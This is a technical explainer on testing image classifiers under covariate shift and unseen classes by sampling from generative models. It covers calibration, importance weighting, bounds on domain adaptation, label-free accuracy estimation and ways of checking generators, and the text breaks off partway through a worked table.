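# Testing classifiers on shifted inputs and unseen classes by sampling from a generative model of the target distribution

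## Background: confidence, distribution shift and unseen classes

A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Its makers usually train it on labelled examples and test it on others held back from the same collection. The test score holds for inputs like those in the collection. In use, the classifier will also receive other inputs, such as scans from a different hospital, drawings instead of photographs, or objects of a kind absent from the training data. One way to test it on these is to build a generative model of them, which can produce as many new examples as the tester wants, and search its output for examples to which the classifier gives a chosen answer with a chosen degree of confidence. A person then checks whether the answers are right.

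### What a classifier computes

A classifier f takes an input x and returns K non-negative numbers, one for each class, that sum to one and so have the form of probabilities. A classifier of handwritten digits has K = 10, and for a badly written 7 it might return 0.70 for "7", 0.25 for "1" and small amounts for the other eight digits. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. The classifier also has a confidence in each other class, such as 0.25 for "1" here. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) allow a confidence to take any value from zero upwards, but the questions about calibration below only make sense for a number between 0 and 1.

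In a neural network the K probabilities usually come out of a last step called softmax. The network first computes a score s_k for each class k, which may be any number, positive or negative. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

The division in softmax makes the probabilities sum to one, but it also discards the overall level of the scores. For example, if a classifier for cats and dogs scores a picture 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", its confidence in "cat" is about 0.95. If the scores were −6 and −9, its confidence would still be about 0.95, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Low scores for both classes might have indicated that the picture shows neither animal, but the probabilities don't show whether the scores were low.

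A classifier with only the classes cat and dog must label a picture of an aeroplane as one or the other, and the larger of its two probabilities is at least one half (with K classes, at least 1/K). Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, made this point early about networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. In their examples, a network labelled a picture of rocks as a baseball and a picture of a fish as a hammerhead shark. They found that low confidence reveals only a small fraction of such inputs.

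Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this results from how classifiers are trained. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns the features that distinguish them, but not necessarily those that distinguish both from aeroplanes. If an aeroplane shares one of the learned features, the network may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues also tested 14 ImageNet classifiers, setting a certainty threshold that 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures passed. On average, more than 60% of pictures from other collections passed too. Results depend heavily on the data. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. A randomly chosen garment received a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen digit about 97% of the time, but some garments still received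 very low uncertainty.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with the share of its predictions that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Y is the correct class, Ŷ the predicted class and P̂ the confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.95 and 80 of them are right. A calibrated classifier would have got about 95 right. The gap is 0.15, and since confidence exceeds accuracy, the classifier is overconfident. The 20 wrong answers are confident errors, meaning wrong predictions made with confidence above a stated threshold, here say 0.9. Calibration would reduce their number but would not abolish them, as a calibrated classifier still gets about five in a hundred wrong at this level.

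Real predictions come with many different confidences, so testers sort them into bins and compare confidence with accuracy in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here n is the total number of predictions, |B_m| the number in bin m, acc(B_m) the share of them that are right and conf(B_m) their average confidence. For the 100 predictions above, the ECE is 0.15. If the classifier makes another 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.65 and 75 are right, it is underconfident on them by 0.10. The ECE over all 200 is then half of 0.15 plus half of 0.10, or 0.125.

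The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If a tester puts all 200 predictions into one wide bin, their average confidence is 0.80 and their accuracy is 0.775, so the ECE drops to 0.025 although the classifier is the same. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, count this dependence on binning, along with a sensitivity to small test sets, as the major limitation of the ECE, which is still the most popular measure. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) identifies 82 major calibration metrics. A classifier can also have a low ECE without being useful. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a classifier which always reports the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help its user tell which predictions to trust.

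The probability in Guo and colleagues' condition is taken over inputs and their labels, so a classifier's calibration depends on the distribution of inputs and can change when that distribution does. For some years the accepted account was that large networks are overconfident and become more so on shifted inputs. Guo and colleagues had found that the average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy, while a small older network was close to calibrated on the same images.

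That account no longer fits all image classifiers. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer. Shifted inputs generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in old and new networks alike. On ImageNet-V2, a version of the benchmark with a fairly mild real-world shift, the ECE of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while that of the newer ones fell by 0.022 to 0.037 because the shift offset part of their underconfidence. On four sets of medical images the pattern was different, and the type of network mattered more than its generation. Roschewitz and colleagues, who trained 420 models on eight tasks with real-world shifts, found that techniques which improve calibration on shifted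 inputs often worsen it on ordinary ones. Neither good nor poor calibration on the old inputs is a safe guide to a classifier's calibration on new ones, so it has to be measured.

### Shifted inputs and unseen classes

Any such measurement involves a training distribution, p_train, from which the classifier's training inputs came, and a target distribution, p_target, of inputs on which we want to know how the classifier behaves.

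Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs (covariates) while the correct label of each input stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ demographically, while the relation between symptoms and disease is the same in both. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) lists other kinds of shift: changes in how common each class is, in what the members of a class look like, and in the labels that go with the same inputs.

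Importance weighting, which Liu and colleagues credit to Shimodaira, is a classical remedy for covariate shift. It weights each labelled example by p_target(x) / p_train(x), so that inputs common in the target distribution and rare in training count for more. The weights are usually used to train a better predictor, but they can also turn the results on an ordinary test set into an estimate for the target distribution. Weighting becomes a problem where the training distribution has low density. Liu and colleagues construct a simple case in which the ratio grows without limit as x approaches zero, and in such a region a few examples can carry much of the total weight. Outside the support of p_train, where p_train(x) is zero, there are no examples to weight, so someone has to collect or generate new inputs.

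An unseen class occurs in the target distribution but had no examples in training. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, use the example of a self-driving car that was trained on pedestrians, cyclists and cars and then encounters a tandem bicycle. Li and colleagues distinguish this case from covariate shift, which they define as preserving labels, while Valdenegro-Toro counts new classes as covariate shift. The wider usage makes some sense, because the training data contain no label for an input that never occurs in them, so no label has changed. But the distinction is useful for testing. If a classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog", a tester can score it on a drawing of a dog, but no available answer is correct for a fox. Accuracy on foxes is therefore always zero, and the tester can measure only how confident the wrong answers are and which classes they fall into.

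Sometimes a developer has only unlabelled examples from the target distribution before deploying a classifier. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains the classifier on labelled data from a source domain and uses the unlabelled examples to adapt it to the target domain. For instance, a spam filter might learn from a public collection of labelled emails and then adapt to one person's unlabelled inbox. Adversarial discriminative domain adaptation (ADDA), one such method, trains a new encoder so that the features of target inputs resemble those of source inputs. Because the target data have no labels, the adaptation itself provides no direct check on whether the adapted classifier's confident answers are right.

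### Generative models

A classifier maps an input to probabilities over labels, while a generative model produces inputs. The kind of generative model relevant to this testing starts with a latent vector z, a list of numbers drawn at random from a simple distribution such as a bell curve in each coordinate. A map g, called the generator, turns z into an input x = g(z). Each draw of z gives a new input, and nearby values of z often give similar inputs. The distribution of these inputs is the generator distribution, p_gen. It approximates the target distribution, and how well it does so needs checking separately.

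The generator g can be a trained model or a hand-written renderer. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder, which compresses each training image into a region of latent space, together with a decoder, which rebuilds the image from a point in that region. The decoder then serves as the generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and produces a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps. A hand-written renderer needs no training, because a programmer has specified how a scene description (which objects, where, in what colour) becomes a picture. The renderer's latent vector is the scene description, so the tester knows what each picture contains without having to look at it, as somebody usually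 must with a learned generator.

### The datasets

Much of the early work on this kind of testing used small, standard collections of images. MNIST consists of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Fashion-MNIST copies its format with ten kinds of clothing and accessories: T-shirt, trousers, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot. Each has a test set of 10,000 images. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits from photographs of house numbers, with the colours, backgrounds and typefaces found on real buildings. It has the same ten classes as MNIST, so the pair is a convenient case of covariate shift. A classifier that Booth and colleagues trained on SVHN alone got 61% of MNIST digits right.

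CLEVR consists of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. In Booth and colleagues' experiments, the classes are scene descriptions such as "one cube" or "two cylinders", and the test set has 15,000 images. All four collections are far simpler than what classifiers handle in practice, so they are good for showing that a testing method works but provide much weaker evidence about how large modern classifiers fail.

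### What sampling adds to a test set

Booth and colleagues describe testing a classifier by sampling from a distribution that the tester chooses. The tester also specifies the confidence that the classifier should give, and a sampling algorithm searches for inputs that are plausible under the distribution and produce that confidence. A fixed test set contains only the inputs that someone happened to collect, and may include few or none of the interesting ones. Among the 10,000 MNIST test images, Booth and colleagues found 84 that their classifier got wrong with a confidence of at least 0.85. They checked these by hand and found that 60 were mislabeled in the dataset, which left 24 real errors spread over ten digits. In the CLEVR test set they found no scene that the classifier confidently and wrongly took to contain two cylinders, but their sampler produced such scenes. It also produced a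 scene containing only cubes and cylinders in which the classifier was 97.1% confident of a sphere. When they removed one small red cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1%, which strongly suggests that this object caused the mistake. The CLEVR classifier was only about 60% accurate, so errors were easy to find, and sampling for errors does not by itself show how common they are. But a tester who can generate scenes can also change them one object at a time, and can request inputs that the test set lacks, such as those of an unseen class.

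## Choosing the distribution to test on

Before building a generator, a tester has to decide which inputs the test should cover and check whether existing labelled data cover them. Booth and colleagues sort the options by support, the set of inputs to which a distribution gives non-zero probability. The test distribution can equal p_train, or its support can be narrower than p_train's, partly overlap with it, or share nothing with it.

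### Four relations to the training distribution

When the target distribution is the same as the training distribution, an ordinary test set already gives the error rate, so a generator helps only with behaviour that the test set rarely shows. Booth and colleagues looked for ambiguous digits, on which the classifier splits its confidence about evenly between two classes. The 10,000 MNIST test images contained only 12 such digits, covering 10 of the 45 possible pairs of classes. Their sampler found examples for 38 pairs.

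Testing on a narrower distribution can expose confident errors. Booth and colleagues trained a GAN on every MNIST digit except one class, such as the 1s, and then looked for generated images that the classifier confidently labeled as 1. If the GAN produces no 1s, every such image is misclassified, and some turned out to be thin 8s. But digit classifiers normally encounter 1s, so the share of errors in this test doesn't predict the share in ordinary use.

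When the supports of the training and test distributions overlap, the tester can check how the classifier handles new objects in a partly familiar setting. For CLEVR, Booth and colleagues added cones to the scenes and removed the cubes. Scenes with only spheres and cylinders occur in both distributions, while scenes with cones occur only in the test distribution. The classifier predicted with high confidence that some of the new scenes contained a cube, and a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that most affect the prediction, highlighted the cones.

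Two distributions have disjoint supports when they share no inputs. Booth and colleagues trained one classifier on the digits 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9 and a GAN on the other five, so every generated image showed an unseen class and the test involved only extrapolation. Supports can also be disjoint when the classes are the same. For example, SVHN's house numbers and MNIST's digits share practically no images.

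### Reweighting labelled data

Some of these tests need no generator. A tester can find a classifier's error rate on MNIST without 1s by deleting the 1s from the test set. Importance weighting extends this idea to any target distribution that the labelled data cover.

Let ℓ(x) be the loss on input x, which is 1 if the classifier's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The target error is the average of ℓ(x) over p_target. Multiplying and dividing by p_train(x) turns it into an average over p_train:

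target error = ∫ p_target(x) ℓ(x) dx = ∫ p_train(x) · [p_target(x) / p_train(x)] · ℓ(x) dx = E_train[w(x) ℓ(x)]

with w(x) = p_target(x) / p_train(x). The tester can therefore take labelled examples from p_train that the classifier did not train on, multiply each loss by its weight, and average. If 1s make up a tenth of the data, deleting them amounts to giving them a weight of 0 and every other digit a weight of about 1.11.

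The derivation requires p_train(x) to be positive wherever p_target(x) is, because otherwise the ratio doesn't exist. It also requires ℓ(x) to be the same function under both distributions, which is the covariate shift assumption. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, used these weights to fit models. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) gives the identity for any measurable function, not only a loss, and notes that under covariate shift the weights depend only on the inputs. A tester must estimate the weights, but can do so without target labels. Liu and colleagues point out that much existing work assumes the weights are bounded or exactly known.

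Even with exact weights, a few heavily weighted examples can make the estimate very noisy. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, roughly the number of examples drawn directly from the target that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² ≈ n / E_train[w²]

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that, for bounded losses, the mean squared weight controls the variance of the weighted loss, and that a larger mean squared weight means a smaller effective sample size.

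Suppose that inputs are single numbers, with p_train a normal distribution N(0, 1) and p_target the same bell curve moved to the right by m, N(m, 1). Dividing one density by the other gives w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2). The average of exp(2mx) over N(0, 1) is exp(2m²), so

E_train[w²] = exp(−m²) · exp(2m²) = exp(m²)

For 1,000 labelled training-side points, this gives:

| Shift m | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size | Points expected above m |
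|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 368 | 159 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 18 | 23 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 0.12 | 1.3 |

The last column helps explain the collapse. Half the target's inputs lie above m, but at m = 3 only one or two of the 1,000 labelled points do. If the classifier's error rate is 10%, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.6 percentage points at m = 1 and 7 points at m = 2. At m = 3 the estimate is worthless, even though both distributions are supported on the whole number line. A tester who computes n_eff may not notice the problem, because the formula with sums never returns less than one and the points with the largest weights are probably missing from the sample.

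More dimensions make the problem worse. If each of d independent coordinates shifts by m standard deviations, the mean squared weight is exp(dm²). A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels. If they were independent, shifting each by a tenth of a standard deviation would reduce the effective sample size of 1,000 labelled images to 0.4. Real pixels are far from independent, so this overstates the loss, but *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes it as typical of modern high-dimensional problems that the source fails to cover the target.

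Testers can make the weights less extreme by raising them to a power λ below one. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between variance and the extent of the correction. In the example with m = 2, λ = ½ raises the effective sample size to 368. But the weighted data then represent N(1, 1), so the tester gets a precise estimate of performance on the wrong distribution.

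### When labelled data cannot settle the answer

Suppose a share α of the target distribution lies outside the support of p_train, and the classifier's error rate on the rest is e. The target error is then between (1 − α)e and (1 − α)e + α. With α = 0.2 and e = 5%, that is between 4% and 24%. If the two supports are disjoint, α is 1 and the range is 0 to 100%.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove a version of this for learning in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They place source and target inputs at alternating points on a line, so the two distributions look almost the same but share no point. They then define two labelling rules that agree on every source point and disagree on every target point. A learner receives the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target data under either rule, and its classifier's target errors under the two rules add up to 100%.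 So for any learner, one of the rules leads to a target error of at least one half with probability at least one half. A tester with the same data has the same problem, because a classifier with 90% target accuracy under one rule has 10% under the other.

Covariate shift holds in this construction whichever rule is true, because the assumption only requires source and target to agree on the labels of inputs they share, and they share none. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, make the same point in terms of probability theory: the source distribution does not determine label probabilities outside its support, so averaging them over a target outside that support can give an arbitrary result. They instead compare labels at nearby pairs of source and target points. This comparison is well defined when the supports are disjoint, but measuring it requires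 labels from both distributions.

When the source and target supports are disjoint, "the correct label stays the same" therefore means something only if a standard outside the data defines the label. For digits, that standard is human judgement, since people who read house numbers can also read MNIST and would call the same shapes sevens. For a medical scan, it might be a biopsy. The standard determines the target error, but somebody still has to apply it to target inputs to measure that error.

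Overlap isn't always enough either, if nobody knows the weights. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove a lower bound on the examples a learner needs, under assumptions that look generous. Covariate shift holds, the set X of possible inputs is finite, and the source gives each input at least half the probability that the target gives it, so no weight exceeds 2. The learner also knows a very simple family of classifiers, one of which is perfect on the target. As Ben-David (2012) states the result in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, there are such families for which no algorithm can guarantee an error within ε of the best, with probability 1 − δ, from fewer than

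√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

examples, counting labelled source and unlabelled target examples together. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels and ε = δ = 0.1, that is roughly 10^118.

A tester can meet the same obstacle. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly over X and the classifier is wrong on a random half of them. The target covers either exactly the wrong half or exactly the right half, so the classifier's error on it is either 100% or 0%. The tester cannot tell which until some inputs appear in both the labelled and the unlabelled sample. If the weights were known, the tester could tell, because 1,000 labelled examples would be as informative as 500 drawn from the target.

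The bound describes a worst case in which neighbouring inputs may have unrelated labels. Natural images are probably an easier case. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2026) replaces the worst case with an average over possible problems. Ben-David also describes a guarantee for giving each target input the label of its nearest source neighbour, provided that class boundaries mostly run through regions with few inputs. However, in d dimensions, halving the part of that error bound that depends on sample size takes 2^(d+1) times as many labelled examples, or 2,048 times as many for d = 10.

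### Estimating accuracy without target labels

Several methods try to predict a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled target inputs. The simplest uses the classifier's average confidence as the prediction, which works only if the classifier is calibrated on the target. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a classifier gets 80% of its labelled validation examples right. ATC finds the confidence threshold that 80% of all the validation examples exceed, say 0.7. If only 65% of target inputs exceed it, the predicted target accuracy is 65%. Another method trains two networks that differ only in their random choices and uses how often they disagree on target inputs as the predicted error rate. It misses every mistake that the two networks share.

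Garg and colleagues prove that no method of estimating a classifier's target accuracy from labelled source data and unlabelled target data can work for every kind of shift. Without assumptions about the classifier, the tester can identify its target accuracy only if assumptions about the shift determine the label probabilities of target inputs. For instance, the same data may be compatible both with covariate shift and with a change in how common each class is, and the classifier's error differs between the two.

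In the paper's experiments, ATC predicted accuracy well on many shifts. Its average error was as low as 0.8 percentage points on re-collected versions of ImageNet and similar natural shifts. On new subpopulations, meaning kinds of object that were absent from training but belong to known classes, ATC was off by 7 to 18 points on average, and the disagreement method was off by 21 to 30. Unseen classes would be harder still. If a cat-and-dog classifier's confidence exceeds ATC's threshold on 40% of fox pictures, ATC predicts 40% accuracy, but the true accuracy is zero.

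*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. Each method was scored on how well it ranked the models by accuracy on each dataset, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation. On small photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, ATC scored 0.95 and agreement between models scored 0.99. Both also did very well on some natural shifts, including ImageNet-V2. But on TerraInc, a set of photographs from new camera locations, they scored only 0.37 and 0.42, and none of the ten methods reached 0.7. On the hardest subgroup of a chest X-ray dataset, ATC fell to 0.05 and agreement to −0.53, which means agreement tended to rank the worse models higher. Yu and colleagues suspect that spurious correlations make the models overconfident. For example, in a dataset of faces where most of the blond people are women,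 models tend to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. Even a high score doesn't show that a method estimates accuracy well, since it can rank models perfectly while overstating the accuracy of all of them.

Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) found that ATC and disagreement could greatly overestimate accuracy on two real networks of linked items. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust confidence separately for each class, because classifiers are often overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones. They also combine several confidence scores. Together, these changes cut estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. They mainly consider acquisition shifts,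 such as a change of scanner, and fit their corrections on source data. These kinds of methods are good for monitoring shifts similar to those they have already been checked on, but they can't replace labels on an unfamiliar shift.

### Which data to use

The choice depends on how precisely the error rate must be measured. Measuring an error rate e with standard error s requires about e(1 − e)/s² independent target examples, or about 225 for an error rate near 10% and a standard error of 2 percentage points.

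If the labelled data have an effective sample size above this, and there is good reason to believe the labels have not changed, reweighting takes the least effort. It works best when the shift involves one or two recorded variables. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients in the test set and 30% in the target, but sick patients look the same in both, as do healthy patients. Weights of 3 for the sick and 0.78 for the healthy give 1,000 examples an effective sample size of 692. In the bell-curve example, by contrast, an effective sample size of 225 requires about 12,000 labelled points at m = 2 and 1.8 million at m = 3.

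When reweighting is inadequate and target inputs are available, the tester should label a random sample of them. About 225 are enough, no matter how far the target distribution is from the training data, and the result doesn't depend on estimated weights or a generator.

Generated data are useful when inputs are too rare or dangerous to collect or do not exist yet, and when a test requires many examples of one behaviour. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) describe synthetic images as a probe that lets researchers vary conditions and identify failures. They also say that differences between synthetic and real images often make detectors trained on synthetic images do worse on real ones. These differences matter in testing too, since a classifier may fail on a generated image because of a flaw in the image.

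A generator can also help when real data from the target distribution are scarce. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) trains generators on real test sets, mostly tabular, and uses them to produce more examples of small subgroups and shifted populations. The resulting estimates were more accurate than those from the real test data alone. The generator adds no new information, but it can apply patterns from the whole dataset to a region with few examples. Because it supplies both the inputs and the labels, its mistakes directly affect the estimate. The paper therefore trains several generators and uses the spread of their results as a measure of uncertainty, though this spread doesn't measure errors that all the generators share. An error rate on generated data is a rate under p_gen, which may differ from the target distribution, so it is worth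 labelling real target inputs as a check, even if only a few dozen are available.

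## Building the generator and checking it

After choosing a target distribution, the tester needs a generator to produce inputs from it. The generator can be a renderer, a network trained on examples from the target, or a large pretrained image model steered with text or pictures. Its samples always come from p_gen rather than p_target, and how the two differ depends on the type of generator.

### Renderers

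With a renderer, the tester specifies the distribution as probabilities over scene descriptions. This requires no target images, and the descriptions provide exact labels. But someone must model every object, material and light source that matters, which is easy for coloured cubes but laborious for a city street. Rendering can also be slow. In Booth and colleagues' experiments, each sampling step for CLEVR took 3.75 seconds on a single graphics card, so a run of 500 samples took about half an hour.

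Rendered scenes lack whatever the programmer did not think to include. Hofmeijer and colleagues also describe evidence that synthetic images vary less than real ones in fine detail, probably because their textures are more uniform. They report that wide variation in lighting, texture and pose often helps training more than visual realism does. Wide variation also helps find failures in testing, but the share of failures among such scenes is not an error rate for any real setting if nobody knows how common each condition is in practice.

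### Generators trained on target data

A VAE, GAN or diffusion model learns the distribution from examples, so the tester needs a reasonably large sample of target inputs, though not necessarily labels. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) trained four generators from scratch on six image collections. The four were a VAE, two diffusion models (DDPM and VP-SDE) and a flow-matching model, which learns a velocity field that carries noise to images. The VAE produces an image in one pass through its decoder, while the flow-matching model took 50 steps per image and the diffusion models took 250 and 500. The number of steps matters because a search for inputs with a requested confidence runs the generator many times.

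The length of the latent vector also matters. Booth and colleagues describe their method as limited to low-dimensional latent spaces. A VAE or GAN can work from a short vector, but a diffusion model starts from as many random numbers as the image has values, unless a VAE compresses the images first.

Each type typically distorts the distribution in its own way. VAE images are blurry, which may be why Booth and colleagues easily found ambiguous digits with a VAE but rarely with a GAN. GANs are prone to mode collapse, where the generator produces only some of the kinds of input in its training data. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, add that models built from smooth transformations blur sharp edges in a distribution and leave some probability in the gaps between separate clusters. Any continuous map g from a bell-curve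 latent space has a similar problem. If some values of z give 3s and others give 8s, the values in between must give intermediate shapes, even if nobody writes such digits.

### Pretrained diffusion models

A diffusion model pretrained on a large image collection needs few or no target examples. The tester can describe the input in words, such as "a tandem bicycle on a wet road", or start from a real photograph and use the model to insert an object or change the weather. This is convenient for unseen classes, because the diffusion model's training data may well include classes that the classifier's training data lacks.

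Much of the work then moves from training to checking. Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, used an image model to add debris to the road in real frames from drone videos. An automatic screen rejected blurred or implausible results, a person reviewed every remaining image, an annotator drew boxes around the debris and a second person checked the boxes. Even when the model starts from a real frame, it may change other parts of the picture.

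An image model's distribution is also harder to specify than a renderer's. It depends on the prompts and on the training images, which probably favour typical views of an object over awkward ones. Steering the model towards a classifier's mistakes can change what the images show, which distorts the distribution further.

### Leaving a class out

Booth and colleagues left out the 1s in an MNIST test. This design, called class exclusion, needs no labelling as long as the generator never produces the excluded class.

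With a renderer, the condition holds by construction, because a scene description without cubes can't produce a cube. With a learned generator it is an assumption, because a few mislabelled 4s may remain among the 9s in the training data, for example. But the design can fail even with perfect training labels. Some people write a 9 without closing the loop at the top, which makes it look like a common form of 4. Suppose a GAN trained without 4s produces this shape and the classifier classifies it as a 4 with 0.98 confidence. Under the design this is a confident error, but a person would also read the image as a 4, and there is no writer whose intention could settle which digit it is. Booth and colleagues found particular styles of 6 and 9 among the images classified as 4, and remark that a human might make the same mistakes.

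Searching for high confidence makes this problem much worse than it would be in a random sample. Suppose people would read one in 1,000 of the generated digits as a 4, and the classifier confidently labels all of these as 4s, along with one in 2,000 of the other digits. Then two thirds of the confident 4s are correct by human standards, although all of them count as errors under this design. If a better classifier mislabels only one in 20,000 of the other digits this way, about 95% of its supposed errors are correct. Class exclusion is an easy way to collect candidate errors, but somebody needs to check them before they are counted, unless the excluded class looks nothing like the others.

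### Comparing generated inputs with real ones

The usual check on a generator is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A pretrained image network turns each real and generated image into a list of features, and FID compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Here r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values are better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation.

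Booth and colleagues' GANs had an FID of 11.8 on MNIST and 29.4 on Fashion-MNIST, and their VAEs had 72.3 and 87.9. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because Kua and Song's diffusion and flow-matching models scored between 3.0 and 8.0 on the same two datasets, though differences in setup make the comparison rough.

FID treats each set of features as if it followed a bell curve. Suppose that half of the real images have a feature value of −1 and half have +1, while the generated values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two sets have the same mean and standard deviation, so the FID for this feature is zero, even though most generated values fall between −1 and +1, where there are no real ones. Diefenbacher and colleagues also point out that an FID doesn't directly yield a p-value or confidence interval. They prefer the Kernel Inception Distance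 (KID), which adds the average similarity of image pairs within the real set to that of pairs within the generated set, then subtracts twice the average similarity of pairs across the two sets. With KID, a tester can calculate whether a difference is larger than chance would produce.

The usefulness of Fréchet distance depends heavily on which network supplies the features. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) compared the Fréchet distance of synthetic datasets with the performance of classifiers trained on them. Smaller distances should go with better performance, giving a correlation near −1. The correlation was −0.96 with one network's features, but 0.11 with DINOv2's and 0.52 with CLIP's, so with CLIP larger distances tended to go with better performance. These results concern usefulness for training, not validity for testing,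 but a measure this sensitive to the feature network is a weak basis for trusting a test set.

A classifier two-sample test is more direct. The tester trains a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell real inputs from generated ones, and measures its accuracy on held-out examples of both. If C(x) is the probability it gives to "real", and it saw equal numbers of each kind in training, then

p_target(x) / p_gen(x) ≈ C(x) / (1 − C(x))

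A C of 0.8 means inputs like x are about four times as common in the target as in the generator's output. The tester can inspect the inputs with the most extreme ratios to find what the generator gets wrong. The ratios can also correct an error estimate, as importance weights with p_gen in place of p_train, as long as the generator produces every kind of target input often enough.

Discriminator accuracy near 50% suggests that the generated samples resemble real ones, but the discriminator may just be too weak to tell them apart. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) notes that this problem remains even in a test with several discriminators, and that ranking generators with such a test takes far more computation than FID. High accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a discriminator may rely on a faint texture that has no effect on the classifier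 under test.

Neither FID nor discriminator accuracy separates unrealistic images from missing ones. Density and coverage, which Naeem and colleagues introduced in 2020, do. Around each real input, the tester draws a ball in feature space that reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. With N real inputs and M generated ones,

density = (number of times a generated input falls inside a real input's ball) / (kM)

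coverage = (number of real inputs whose ball contains a generated input) / N

If a tenth of real 7s have a crossbar and the generator never draws one, its density can still be close to 1, the value for a perfect generator, but its coverage on 7s is at most about 0.9. Low coverage is probably a more serious fault for testing than low density, because a person can discard bad images but can't notice missing ones.

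A generator that copies its training examples can get misleadingly good scores on all of these measures. In *Beyond Realism* (Simionescu and Costa, 2026), raising the share of copied training examples in a generated dataset made it mix better with real data but reduced the benefit of adding it to a training set. A copied target input is still a valid test input, but it adds nothing new. If the classifier trained on the same image, its accuracy will also look too high.

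### How far the error rates can differ

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs A:

d_TV(p_target, p_gen) = max over A of |p_target(A) − p_gen(A)|

One such set contains the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Its probability is the classifier's error rate, so

|error on p_target − error on p_gen| ≤ d_TV(p_target, p_gen)

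The inputs here carry their labels, so a generated 9 labelled as a 4 also adds to the distance.

For example, suppose that handwritten digits come in four styles, and that the digits within each style are the same in both distributions:

| Style | Share of target | Share of generated digits | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 50% | 58% | 1% |
| Slanted | 30% | 32% | 4% |
| Thick strokes | 15% | 10% | 10% |
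| Broken strokes | 5% | 0% | 60% |

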